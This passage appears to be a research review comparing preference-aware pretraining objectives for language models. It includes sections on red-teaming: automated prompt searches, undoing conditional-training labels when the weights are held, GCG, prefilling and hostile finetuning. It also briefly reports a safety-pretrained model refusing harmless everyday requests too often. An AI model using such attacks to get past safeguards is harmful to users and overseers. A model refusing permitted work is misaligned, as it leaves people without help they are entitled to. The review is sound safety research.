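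How much the weights matter depends on $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues do not report the weights, but they can be calculated from the published settings. For toxicity, scores run from −1 to 0 and $\beta$ was 1, so the most toxic sentence possible keeps $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its weight. The insult in the cycling post scores −0.85 and keeps 43%. If two of ten equally common continuations are insults like that one, reweighting reduces the share of insults an ideal learner writes from 20% to 9.7%. A filter or a mask that caught both insults would reduce it to zero.

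Reward-weighted regression was nearly the same as imitation on the personal information and Python tasks, because both used a $\beta$ of 10, which makes the weights almost equal. In the personal information task, "Marie Curie worked in Paris." scores −0.071 and keeps 99.3% of its weight. Even an implausible sentence with one detection per character would keep 90%. In the Python task, a line with one violation in 20 characters keeps 99.5%.

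With a smaller $\beta$ of 0.1, the cycling insult would keep only 0.02% of its weight while its harmless neighbours kept more than 99%, which amounts to masking the insult. It's unclear whether Korbak and colleagues tried values that small for toxicity, so the slight reduction in misalignment they found may be due more to mild weights than to weighting in general.

Reward-weighted regression was also designed to run repeatedly. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes its original use, in which an agent acts, the developer fits a new agent to the recorded actions with these weights, and the new agent then acts. Each round applies the weights again, so after three rounds the insults in the example would fall from 20% to 1.9%. Pretraining on a fixed corpus is a single round, because people wrote the text and it doesn't improve as the model does.

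### Advantage-weighted regression

Peng and colleagues changed the method by comparing each reward with the reward expected in the same situation. The difference is called the *advantage*. An agent that scores 5 where 2 is normal has done better than one that scores 8 where 9 is normal, though plain reward weighting would give the second more weight. This change had a large effect in their experiments on simulated robots and animated characters.

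To apply the idea to text, Korbak and colleagues added a *value head* to the model, a single linear layer that takes the network's internal state at each token and outputs an estimate $V$ of the segment's preference score. The advantage of a token is $A = R - V$. The model and the value head train together to maximise

$$\lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \exp\left(\frac{A(x^i_j)}{\beta}\right) \log \pi_\theta\left(x^i_j \mid \text{all earlier tokens}\right) \;-\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(V(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\right)^2$$

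The first part of the objective is weighted imitation, and the second penalises bad estimates. Since the value head shares every other layer with the language model, training it to estimate scores also changes the representations used to generate text. The setting $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. It was 0.5 for toxicity and personal information and 0.05 for Python.

The weights for the cycling post depend on what the value head estimates. If it gives −0.1 at every token, and $\beta$ is 1 as in the toxicity task, they are:

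| Segment | Preference score | Reward-weighted | Advantage-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cable frays where it enters the housing. | −0.0002 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Anyone who missed that is a worthless idiot. | −0.85 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Replace the cable and the housing together. | −0.0003 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The insult still gets 43% as much weight as its neighbours. A constant estimate scales all the weights equally, so it has no meaningful effect.

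A useful value head gives different estimates at different points in a text. Partway through a sentence that already looks abusive, it might estimate −0.7. If the sentence turns out to be an insult and scores −0.85, its remaining tokens get a weight of 0.86. If it ends harmlessly and scores −0.1, they get 1.82. Plain reward weighting would give 0.43 and 0.90. Both methods weight the harmless ending 2.1 times as heavily as the insult, so an ideal learner ends up with the same distribution under either, as long as the estimate depends only on the earlier text.

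Reward weighting and advantage weighting differ in how much a small model learns from each kind of passage. Reward weighting trains the model less on contexts where abuse is likely, because most of what follows them scores badly. Advantage weighting restores that training and puts extra weight on the rare cases where a passage recovers. This should help the model continue calmly from an ugly prompt, at least if $\beta$ is low enough for differences between endings to matter.

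A low $\beta$ is riskier here, though. Preference scores never exceed zero, so plain reward weights never exceed 1, but an advantage can be positive, which gives a weight above 1. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a harmless sentence for which the value head predicted a score of −0.85 would get a weight of almost 5,000. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because a few very large ones can ruin an update.

Korbak and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for advantage weighting on the personal information task, where scores are much closer to zero. If the value estimates are equal, the sentence about Marie Curie then gets half the weight of a sentence without names, compared with 99.3% under reward weighting. The two methods should have behaved quite differently on this task, but in 2023 they tended to perform about equally poorly. Mild weights can explain why reward weighting did poorly there, but not why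 advantage weighting did.

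## Alignment against capability: the results side by side

In the 2023 comparison, all five alternatives to imitation lowered the misalignment score, though the two weighted regressions lowered it only slightly. On toxicity, Korbak and colleagues report an average score of 0.0141 for the model trained by imitation and 0.0011 for the model trained conditionally. Both models had only 124 million parameters and were scored on text they generated without a prompt.

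Detoxify gives even harmless text a small score. Only about 5% of the sentences in the training corpus scored below 0.00056, so an average of 0.0011 is probably close to the score for ordinary harmless prose, and no method could have done much better on this measure.

### Misalignment and KL from GPT-3

Korbak and colleagues published most of their other results as points in plots, without exact numbers, so the table below ranks the five alternatives against each other. "KL" means KL divergence from GPT-3, and lower is better for both measures.

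| Objective | Toxicity | Personal information | Python style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Highest misalignment (0.0141) | Highest misalignment | Highest misalignment |
| Conditional training | Lowest misalignment (0.0011), lowest KL | Lowest misalignment (0.0013), on the Pareto frontier | Second-lowest misalignment, on the Pareto frontier |
| Filtering | Second-lowest misalignment | Second-lowest misalignment, highest KL | Lowest misalignment, highest KL |
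| Unlikelihood | Large drop in misalignment | Small drop | Small drop |
| Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression | Small drop, clear loss of capability | Small drop, clear loss of capability | Small drop, clear loss of capability |

On toxicity, choosing conditional training over the four alternatives involved no trade-off between alignment and capability. On personal information, it had the lowest misalignment, but at least one other method must have had a lower KL, because the researchers place conditional training on the frontier without calling it strictly best.

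The paper contradicts itself about Python. The main figure's caption describes conditional training as strictly optimal on that task, but the text reports a lower misalignment score for filtering. These can't both be true, because a strictly optimal method would do best on both alignment and capability. Conditional training was on the frontier in all three tasks according to both the caption and the text, and the text adds that no other alternative was.

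The best methods also cut the expected maximum toxicity score among 25 samples by about an order of magnitude, so the worst outputs improved along with the average. Conditional training reduced the number of very high scores the most. Misalignment was still falling when training ended for conditional training and filtering, and Korbak and colleagues expect that more data would lower it further.

A misalignment score of 0.0013 on personal information is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to one detection in about 770 characters. A text of 128 tokens, with perhaps 550 characters, would contain 0.7 detections on average. The model evidently still named people and places fairly often, which is reassuring for its usefulness but means that it was still producing what the scorer penalises.

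Filtering's high KL on two tasks probably has more than one cause. Repeating the remaining text gives the model less varied training data, but the toxicity filter also repeated its text, about four times, and filtering did not have the highest KL on that task. The choice of scorer may matter more. A filter that counts names and places removes whole kinds of document, such as news and history, and a model trained on few of them will assign a low probability to GPT-3's versions of them.

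Unlikelihood's weak result on Python is puzzling. Unlikelihood training on that task was close to loss masking, which should have left the model writing mostly tidy code, but the misalignment score barely changed. Loss masking did much better in Wang and colleagues' later experiments on Reddit posts, so the problem may be specific to code, where a line's score can depend on the lines before it.

### Tests with right answers

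KL from GPT-3 is biased towards imitation, so the other capability tests are a useful check. On LAMBADA, conditional training was slightly more accurate than imitation in both the toxicity and personal-information tasks. The other alternatives to imitation mostly lost accuracy, especially in the toxicity task. Unlikelihood matched imitation on personal information but did very badly on toxicity.

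The GLUE results come with figures. Each is an average over the eight tasks, with the standard deviation over the three rounds of finetuning.

| Objective | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 72.1 ± 0.74 | 72.1 ± 0.66 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 ± 0.60 | 72.5 ± 0.91 |
| Filtering | 71.0 ± 0.47 | 71.4 ± 0.55 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 ± 0.39 | 72.9 ± 0.61 |
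| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 ± 0.83 | 72.7 ± 0.41 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 ± 1.57 | 70.1 ± 2.29 |

For comparison, a network of the same design with no pretraining scored 53.4, and OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 76.0. Pretraining by imitation on the toxicity corpus raised the score 18.7 points above the untrained network's. Conditional training raised it by 18.0 points, filtering by 17.6, and reward weighting by only 4.8.

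On the personal information task, most methods scored within error of one another. Three of the five alternatives to imitation scored above it, and unlikelihood had the highest average. These results give no reason to think that training on preference scores damages what a model learns about language.

The error bars are also too narrow for comparing objectives. The researchers repeated the finetuning but pretrained each model only once, so the bars leave out random variation between pretraining runs. Reward weighting on personal information gives a rough idea of how large that variation might be. As the previous section showed, its weights were almost all close to 1, and it used the same batch size and learning rate as imitation, so it was nearly a second run of the same training. It still scored 2 points lower than imitation. If nothing else differed between the two runs, gaps of about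 a point between imitation, conditional training and filtering are very weak evidence that one objective is better than another.

In the toxicity experiments, unlikelihood training reduced capability unevenly across tasks. On judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, the imitation model scored 89.0, the unlikelihood model 81.9 and the network without pretraining 79.9, so unlikelihood lost most of the benefit of pretraining. On deciding whether a passage answers a question, unlikelihood scored 83.3 against 84.0 for imitation. One possible explanation is that harsh reviews use much of the same vocabulary as insults, and the model was trained not to predict that vocabulary. However, it lost just as much on rating how similar two sentences are, a task with no obvious connection to abuse.

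Conditional training was weakest on code. Ordinary pretraining led the alternatives by more on HumanEval than on the prose tests, and only filtering caught up with it, and only at pass@100. Filtering and both weighted regressions matched or beat conditional training, and unlikelihood always came last. The abstract's claim that conditional training maintains the performance of ordinary pretraining is therefore fair only for prose.

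The way the researchers ran HumanEval may have lowered conditional training's score. They blocked the model from generating either label after the first one, so nearly every line it wrote was in an unlabelled format that it had rarely seen in training. Nobody seems to have tested whether allowing the labels would close the gap.

The methods also differed in how varied their output was, which Korbak and colleagues measured for the toxicity and personal-information models. Unlikelihood and the weighted regressions used about as wide a range of words as imitation but repeated themselves slightly more within a text. Conditional training, and to some extent filtering, produced a narrower range of words overall but little extra repetition. One would expect a narrower range from a model that avoids abuse or names. None of the models collapsed into repeating itself or writing the same thing every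 time.

### Undertrained weighted regressions

The poor capability of the weighted regressions on toxicity is probably an artefact of their training settings. Korbak and colleagues do not say this; it is an inference from the settings they published.

The weighted regressions used a batch size of 1,024 on toxicity, while the other methods used 64. Assuming GPT-2's usual sequences of 1,024 tokens, the token budget allows about 3,200 updates at the larger batch size and 50,700 at the smaller. Averaging over more text makes each update more accurate, so a developer can often compensate for fewer updates by taking bigger steps. But reward weighting used the same learning rate as imitation, 0.0005, so the model took far fewer steps of about the same size.

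The objective itself can't explain reward weighting's 14-point loss on GLUE. The toxicity weights were mild, and harmless sentences kept nearly all of their weight, so reward weighting trained on most of the corpus almost exactly as imitation did. With the same number of updates, it should have learned about as much.

The reward-weighted model's scores on individual GLUE tasks look like those of a model that had barely started learning. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it scored 56.4, compared with 57.8 for the network with no pretraining and 77.9 for the imitation model.

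The results for advantage weighting support the same explanation. On toxicity, its learning rate was 0.001, twice that of reward weighting, and it kept two thirds of the benefit of pretraining, while reward weighting kept a quarter. On personal information, where every method used a batch size of 64, advantage weighting scored 72.7 on GLUE and imitation scored 72.1. The large loss of pretraining benefit did not occur with the smaller batch, but the task and $\beta$ also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

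There is some evidence that the batch size was not the whole problem. The weighted regressions also lost accuracy on LAMBADA in the personal-information task, where they had the full number of updates. The researchers chose the large batch for its lower training loss, but it's hard to see why 3,200 updates would have given reward weighting a lower loss than 50,700, unless noise or an implementation detail affected the search.

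More updates would probably not have made the models trained with weighted regression much better aligned. They gained little on the personal information task, even though the smaller batch gave them more updates. For reward weighting, the mild weights are enough to explain the small gain. A fully trained reward-weighted model would most likely have performed much like one trained by imitation, with slightly lower misalignment and a low KL.

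That would still affect the ranking on toxicity. If such a model had a lower KL than conditional training, it would also be on the Pareto frontier, and conditional training would no longer be strictly best. Conditional training would stay on the frontier, because no other objective came close to its misalignment score. The 2023 results are therefore good evidence that conditional training worked well in a small model, but weak evidence that weighting by reward damages such a model.

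Conditional training also had a small advantage during sampling, because its model was prompted with a "good" label while the imitation model had no prompt. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* repeats the 2023 toxicity measurement on models prompted with the web address of English Wikipedia. The address reduced toxicity even in an ordinarily trained model, and reduced it more in a model trained with web addresses in front of its documents. A fairer baseline in 2023 would have been an imitation model prompted with something typical of reputable text, and conditional training would probably have beaten it by less than a factor of 13.

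### Partial tests at larger scale

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of all five objectives at any scale. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, still cite the 2023 study for its comparison. They extend conditional training from two labels to a vocabulary of 844 text features in a three-billion-parameter model. However, they compare it with other ways of steering a model, not with filtering, unlikelihood or reward weighting. The remaining evidence covers two or three objectives at a time.

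In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared filtering out toxic text with penalizing it during training. They trained models of 160 million to one billion parameters from scratch, with four passes over a billion tokens of web text. Their filter replaced documents that Detoxify scored above 0.25 with clean ones. For the penalty, they estimated how much each training token pushed a model towards toxic output, used these estimates to select about 2% of tokens, and trained the model to make those tokens less likely.

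The toxicity results show how often Detoxify rated at least one of a model's 25 continuations of a harmless prompt as toxic. Perplexity and LAMBADA accuracy were measured on non-toxic text.

| Model | Training | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | Imitation | 31.9% | 25.84 | 45.0% |
| | Filtering | 17.6% | 25.63 | 44.0% |
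| | Penalty | 2.4% | 26.77 | 43.3% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Imitation | 33.5% | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| | Filtering | 20.1% | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| | Penalty | 2.9% | 22.22 | 46.4% |

Filtering did little harm to capability here. It even lowered perplexity slightly, perhaps because the filtered corpus was more like the non-toxic test text. This filter was far more lenient than the one from 2023, and fresh documents replaced the deleted ones, so the model did not have to train repeatedly on a small corpus. A developer with text to spare can evidently filter with less loss of capability than the 2023 results imply, but a lenient filter also leaves a lot of toxicity.

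The penalty was much more effective but reduced capability more, raising perplexity by 4% in the smaller model and 19% in the larger one. Coalson and colleagues attribute the larger increase to the small amount of training data for the larger models and expect the method to scale well. They may be right, but the form of the penalty could also matter. It gives each selected token a constant negative weight, whereas the 2023 unlikelihood objective penalizes a token less as it becomes less likely. But that objective also reduced capability on the toxicity task.

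Coalson and colleagues also offer a rare check on how much an improvement depends on the scorer. They used Detoxify both to pick the toxic examples that guided the penalty and to grade the results. By Detoxify's scores, the penalty lowered the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation by a factor of more than 11 in the billion-parameter model. When they graded the same model's output with a different classifier, trained to detect implied insults and stereotypes, the share fell from 35.1% to 15.4%, a factor of 2.3. Some of the difference is to be expected, because the second classifier detects a subtler kind of toxicity. Even so, the factor of 13 for conditional training in 2023 could shrink a good deal under another scorer.

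Model size can change how filtering compares with keeping everything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares training on raw web text with training on several filtered versions of it. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely to do better on the raw text than on four of the filtered versions, however long it trained. Larger models eventually did better on the raw text than on filtered versions, and the larger the model, the earlier in training this happened. These filters removed repetitive or low-quality pages, not offensive ones. But the 2023 models were small enough that filtering may have compared better with conditional training, which keeps all the text, than it would in a large model trained for long enough.

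The closest recent equivalent to the 2023 design comes from robotics. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They used 5,000 human demonstrations of varying quality, each scored by how steadily it progressed towards its goal, and compared imitation against filtering, conditioning and a form of advantage weighting. Within each model, all the methods had the same data and training budget. After finetuning, they tested every version on 24 tasks, with 50 trials of each.

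The best method differed across the three models. Conditioning did best in one. In another, conditioning and weighting did about equally well, and both beat filtering. In the third, filtering and weighting did best, and filtering beat conditioning in all four settings where the two could be compared directly. Weighting was competitive in two of the three models, which fits the suspicion that it was not tested fairly in 2023.

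One version of conditioning, which used a single label for each whole demonstration, had a higher success rate than imitation in all three models. The rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8% in the weakest model, from 25.8% to 27.8% in the next and from 57.4% to 58.0% in the strongest. With 1,200 trials for each version, only the weakest model's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce.

Labels for whole demonstrations also beat labels for short stretches of movement in five of six comparisons, the reverse of what Korbak and colleagues found for documents and sentences. A pause in a robot's movement may be wasted time or careful aim, and only the rest of the demonstration shows which. An insult, by contrast, is usually recognisable from its own sentence. Robot demonstrations also lack the conflict between alignment and capability that was central to the 2023 comparison. A robot can learn little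 about doing a task well from a clumsy demonstration, so Yan and colleagues could judge every method by success alone.

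## Behaviour under adversarial prompts

The 2023 misalignment scores in the previous section come from text that the models wrote without a prompt. In real use, users write prompts and may want the model to misbehave. *Red-teaming* means searching for prompts that make a model produce undesirable text. Korbak and colleagues did this for every objective and task in their comparison.

### An automated search for bad prompts

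The researchers used a second model, InstructGPT, as the attacker. They started with a pool of prompts written by people, taking difficult ones from RealToxicityPrompts for toxicity and writing their own for the other two tasks. The target model responded to each prompt 512 times, and the prompt's score was the average misalignment score of those responses. InstructGPT then wrote a new batch of prompts to add to the pool, using a few existing prompts, mostly high-scoring ones, as examples. Each trial lasted ten rounds, and the researchers ran ten trials for each model.

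The search for adversarial prompts targeted each model's own weaknesses. But the scorer used in training also graded the responses, so the search would have missed prompts that drew out polite insults.

The main measure of robustness is the average score of all the prompts in the pool. By this measure, conditional training and filtering were the most robust objectives overall. After ten rounds, conditional training still beat imitation by up to a factor of ten on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood was the best method on toxicity by a wide margin and the worst on personal information. All the other alternatives to imitation were clearly more robust than imitation on every task.

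Scores were still rising after ten rounds for every objective, so the final scores measure how the models held up against ten rounds of this particular attacker. A longer search would have found prompts that elicited worse outputs.

The search was also weaker against models that already performed well. A prompt's chance of becoming an example grew exponentially with its score, so the search depended on the absolute gaps between scores. On toxicity, the worst prompt found for the imitation model scored 0.96, which with the published settings made it almost 15,000 times as likely to become an example as a prompt scoring zero. For conditional training, the worst prompt scored 0.16 and was only about five times as likely. For unlikelihood, it scored 0.008 and was only 8% more likely, so the attacker was choosing its examples almost at random. A search rescaled to each model might have narrowed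 the differences between models.

Unlikelihood was unusually robust on toxicity both in the search and when Korbak and colleagues gave the models a fixed set of difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. But the same model did very badly at predicting the last word of ordinary passages. Detoxify doesn't check whether a response makes sense, so some of the model's harmless responses may have been incoherent.

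Unlikelihood's failure on personal information is harder to explain. One guess is that it depends on which other tokens are likely, because those receive the probability that the penalty removes. Many of them are harmless words after an abusive opening, but after a heading for contact details nearly all of them begin another name or number. The penalty would then mostly replace one piece of personal information with another.

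### The average prompt and the worst one

An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so the average over a pool can be misleading. Korbak and colleagues also published the three worst prompts they found for imitation and for conditional training on each task. Their scores were:

| Task | Imitation | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.15 |
| Personal information | 0.036, 0.022, 0.020 | 0.058, 0.058, 0.054 |
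| Python style | 0.41, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.71, 0.37, 0.34 |

Conditional training was better at the extreme on toxicity and worse on the other two tasks. The two worse results count against the claim that it is robust, although both need some interpretation.

Each score is for a single prompt, not an average over the ten trials, so one lucky find can determine it. On Python style, the two models differ mainly on their worst prompt, and their second- and third-worst prompts score about the same. On personal information, conditional training's three worst prompts all score higher than any prompt found for imitation, so luck is a less likely explanation. But the researchers searched for prompts separately for each model, so the table doesn't show how the imitation model would have responded to the worst prompts found for conditional training.

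Another problem is that the scorer saw the prompt and response together for Python, but only the response for toxicity and personal information. Suppose the attacker supplies a line with 30 violations in 40 characters, and the model answers with 160 characters of perfect code. The score is still 30/200, or 0.15. The attacker could therefore raise the score by writing messier code, regardless of the model's response. A score as high as 0.71 probably also reflects violations in the response, since even a short, tidy response would have lowered it.

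For personal information, 0.058 means one detection every 17 characters, roughly the length of a short email address. The scorer must have flagged almost all of the text in the responses. All three prompts were lists of placeholder email addresses, and the model presumably continued the list. It may not have exposed anyone, because Scrubadub can't distinguish real addresses from invented ones.

The result still reveals a weakness in the label. In training for the personal information task, "good" preceded only sentences with no detections. The test put "good" before the attacker's text, which contained the kind of sentence that would have been labelled "bad" in training. An ideal learner has no defined behaviour there, because the combination never occurs in its corpus. A real network's output depends on both the label and the text, and in a long list of addresses the text evidently had more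 influence. The response also began in the middle of a sentence, where the model would not be expected to generate a new label.

The label was more robust on toxicity, but a score of 0.16 is not very safe if the attacker can try again. If Detoxify gave every response either 0 or 1, about one response in six to that prompt would be toxic, and twenty attempts would produce at least one toxic response 97% of the time. A single attempt on the imitation model's worst prompt would succeed 96% of the time, so twenty attempts are enough to cancel out the sixfold difference in score. Twenty attempts on unlikelihood's worst prompt would produce a toxic response only 15% of the time.

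Newer studies usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, and this rate also depends heavily on the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack on a Llama 2 chat model and 31% for another. The first attack got 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the second got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues say that success rates measured in such different ways are not comparable.

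The same caution applies to the results in earlier sections. Coalson and colleagues counted a prompt as toxic if any of 25 continuations was toxic, whereas the 2023 red-teaming scores are averages over all 512 responses. The two sets of numbers therefore can't be compared directly, though neither method is wrong.

### Who controls the label

In the 2023 tests, the attacker could only send prompts and read responses. For the model with conditional training, the testers put a "good" label before each prompt and set the probability of the "bad" label to zero throughout the response. A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce both settings.

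Anyone who holds the weights of a conditionally trained model can undo its safeguards by leaving out "good", unblocking "bad" or starting the prompt with "bad". For toxicity this does little harm, since most of the text labelled "bad" was ordinary. It would be worse for personal information, where every sentence labelled "bad" contained at least one detected personal detail, so an ideal learner would write personal details in every sentence after that label. Releasing the weights of this personal-information model would be riskier than releasing those of the imitation model. Models trained with filtering or unlikelihood have no such labels, so an attacker would have to find effective prompts or retrain the model.

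Castillo and colleagues, who extended conditional training to 844 text features, list manipulation of the control channel as a limitation of their method. They expect such manipulation would require *white-box* access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal computations. They also tested white-box attacks on the input, which try to stop the model from showing a requested feature. After these attacks, their 400-million-parameter model scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for showing the feature, while the best of the other steering methods, applied to a matched model, scored at most 0.83. Conditioning can therefore be harder to override than other kinds of steering, provided the attacker can't change the condition.

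Developers also give up control when they let customers finetune a model. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) assume a closed service, where attackers can submit prompts and finetuning data but the provider runs both the finetuning and the finished model. The provider can then mix some safety examples into the customer's data and adjust the prompt format. Without those two measures, the success rate of hostile finetuning against their own model rose from 7% to 79.5%.

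### Adversarial tests since 2025

The 2023 study measured how offensive a model's responses were, how much personal information they revealed, or how untidy their code was. More recent work mostly tests whether a model will help with something harmful, such as fraud or hacking. The tests differ in what the tester is allowed to control.

| Kind of test | What the tester supplies | Test sets and methods in use |
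|---|---|---|
| Completion | The opening of a harmful text | JB-Completions |
| Direct request | A plainly worded harmful request | HarmBench, JailbreakBench, DirectHarm4 |
| Attack on the input | An optimised prompt, or the first words of the response | GCG, prefilling |
| Attack by finetuning | Further training examples, harmless or harmful | GSM8K, Harmful HEx-PHI |
| Needless refusal | Harmless requests | PHTest, Alpaca |

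Base models have not learned to answer requests, so they need to be tested on how they continue a text. *Safety Pretraining* introduced such a test by turning existing collections of harmful requests into unfinished texts. It is the closest modern equivalent to the 2023 red-teaming. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary pretraining continued 44% of the texts harmfully, compared with 11% for a version pretrained with several safety measures.

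Direct harmful requests reveal little difference between models after post-training. *Safety Pretraining* reports that such requests had success rates near zero for all its models, however they were pretrained, once the models had been finetuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Li, Tang and colleagues found the same with other test sets. A developer who tested only direct requests would conclude that pretraining makes no difference.

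In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) therefore test each model as a base model, after instruction tuning, and after further finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Finetuning on GSM8K is supposed to be harmless, but it can weaken a model's refusals. In *Safety Pretraining*, it nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the ordinarily pretrained model. Hostile finetuning, on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, usually weakens refusals more.

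Li and colleagues attacked their 4chan models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for input wording that they describe as a white-box attack. The 2023 attacker had much less information, since it had access only to the target's average scores. Li, Tang and colleagues also use GCG, although their threat model gives attackers no access to the weights, so their test is harsher in this respect than the situation they describe. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's response, is generally even more effective.

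### Filtering under the newer tests

Filtering was among the most robust methods in 2023, but it does much worse in recent tests. Sam and colleagues found that, with ordinary sampling, a base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four they compared. The other three had also trained on rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals, so part of the gap probably comes from that additional data rather than the filtering.

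*Safety Pretraining* makes a cleaner comparison, between a model trained on raw web text and one trained on only the safest part of it. After finetuning on mathematics, the attack success rate was 38.8% for the raw-text model and 43.8% for the safest-text model. The paper's explanation is that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Five points is a small difference, but if filtering worked, removing all but the safest text should have lowered the attack success rate substantially.

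Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial setting that suggests another reason. They trained models with 135 million parameters, about the size of the 2023 models, on invented facts about drugs and their effects. They counted saying what a drug does as harmless, since patients need to know about side effects, and naming a drug that would cause a given injury as harmful. Although they removed every harmful text, the model gave harmful answers to 30.6% of requests for such a drug under prefilling and 43.2% after harmless finetuning. It had apparently learned to reverse the harmless facts. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

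These results are consistent with the 2023 ones. The 2023 toxicity test measured a model's tendency to insult people, which is low in a model trained on text without insults. Filtering out offensive language doesn't remove the knowledge or the tendency to help that a model needs to answer a harmful request politely. Nobody appears to have run the newer tests on all five of the 2023 objectives, so it is unknown whether conditional training or unlikelihood would keep its rank.

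### Judges and prompt sets

A classifier such as Detoxify can't tell whether a response helps someone commit fraud, so recent studies use a language model as the judge. A cheaper method is to search the response for stock phrases of refusal. Li, Tang and colleagues report both for a 1.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary pretraining and safety finetuning:

| Attack | No refusal phrase found | Judged to comply |
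|---|---|---|
| GCG on DirectHarm4 | 89.9% | 21.2% |
| GCG on AdvBench | 33.9% | 35.7% |
| Prefilling | 91.9% | 64.2% |

On DirectHarm4, GCG was almost as successful as prefilling by the phrase search, but the least successful of the three attacks by the judge. Small models often respond to an attack with unrelated or incoherent text, which contains no refusal but is useless. They can also apologise and then answer, which may be why the judge found slightly more successes than the phrase search on AdvBench.

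Judges make mistakes as well, and the mistakes can differ from one model to another. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures, the reported rate will on average be

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and a judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens, for instance, if the judge has $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the first model's responses but $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ on the second's, a difference that its overall accuracy doesn't show.

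This problem affects comparisons of pretraining methods because different training text can change how a model writes as well as what it will do. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model, and say that studies rarely do. The judge's instructions also matter. Under those used by Li, Tang and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the response discusses the harmful behaviour without firmly refusing, so a sober explanation of why something is dangerous could count as a success.

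Some test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests and found that many, such as a question about how websites charge for subscriptions, broke no reasonable rule. Of the ten on political activity, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that answers acceptable requests gets a worse safety score than one that refuses everything.

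*Safety Pretraining* tested for needless refusals with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. A judge sorted the responses into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals, and the safety-pretrained model did no worse than the ordinary one. However, when Li, Tang and colleagues tested the same safety-pretrained model on everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection, it had a helpfulness score of 88.7%, against 93.7% for their own ordinary model. They also found that it followed precise formatting instructions about half as often as their ordinary model, and they attributed both results to excessive refusals.

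## Safety labels in larger models

Korbak and colleagues tested conditional training only in models with 124 million parameters. Other researchers have tried safety labels in models with up to 8.3 billion parameters, and Google used them in PaLM 2, a large model from 2023.

*Dolma* (2024), which presents an open training corpus and reviews how other developers document theirs, reports that Google identified toxic text with Perspective API and addressed toxicity with control tokens. The PaLM 2 report omits the threshold and the unit of text that Google scored, so outsiders cannot reproduce the method from it.

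In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) wrote their labels in ordinary English, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They split their corpus into stretches of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. They labelled a random 90% of the stretches that scored 0.5 or more as "toxic" and a random 90% of those that scored below 0.1 as "non-toxic", and left the rest unlabelled. As a result, 3.7% of the stretches were labelled "toxic", 31.1% were labelled "non-toxic" and 65.1% had no label.

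They compared this with ordinary pretraining and with a filter that replaced every stretch scoring 0.5 or more with harmless text. The table gives results for their largest models (8.3 billion parameters) as changes relative to ordinary pretraining. The first row shows the change in how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic.

| Measure | Filtering | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic at least once in 25 tries | −19.6% | −69.5% |
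| Accuracy on five general benchmarks | −0.1% | +0.7% |
| Recognising offensive text | +11.5% | +12.7% |

The labels worked at least as well in the larger models as in the smaller ones, where they reduced toxicity by 61% on average, compared with 17% for filtering. But they only helped much when the researchers put a "non-toxic" label in front of the test prompt. Without it, the reduction in the smaller models fell by 54 percentage points to about 7%, which is worse than filtering. The comparison also used a lenient filter, which replaced only 4% of the text. The researchers used Perspective API both to label the training text and to grade the output.

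The filtered model recognized offensive text better, which is surprising because other studies found that filtering weakens this ability. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on harmless text assigns low probability to toxic sentences, which could help it distinguish them from harmless ones. Replacing the deleted text probably helped too, since recognition got 8% worse when the researchers removed toxic documents from a smaller model's corpus without replacing them.

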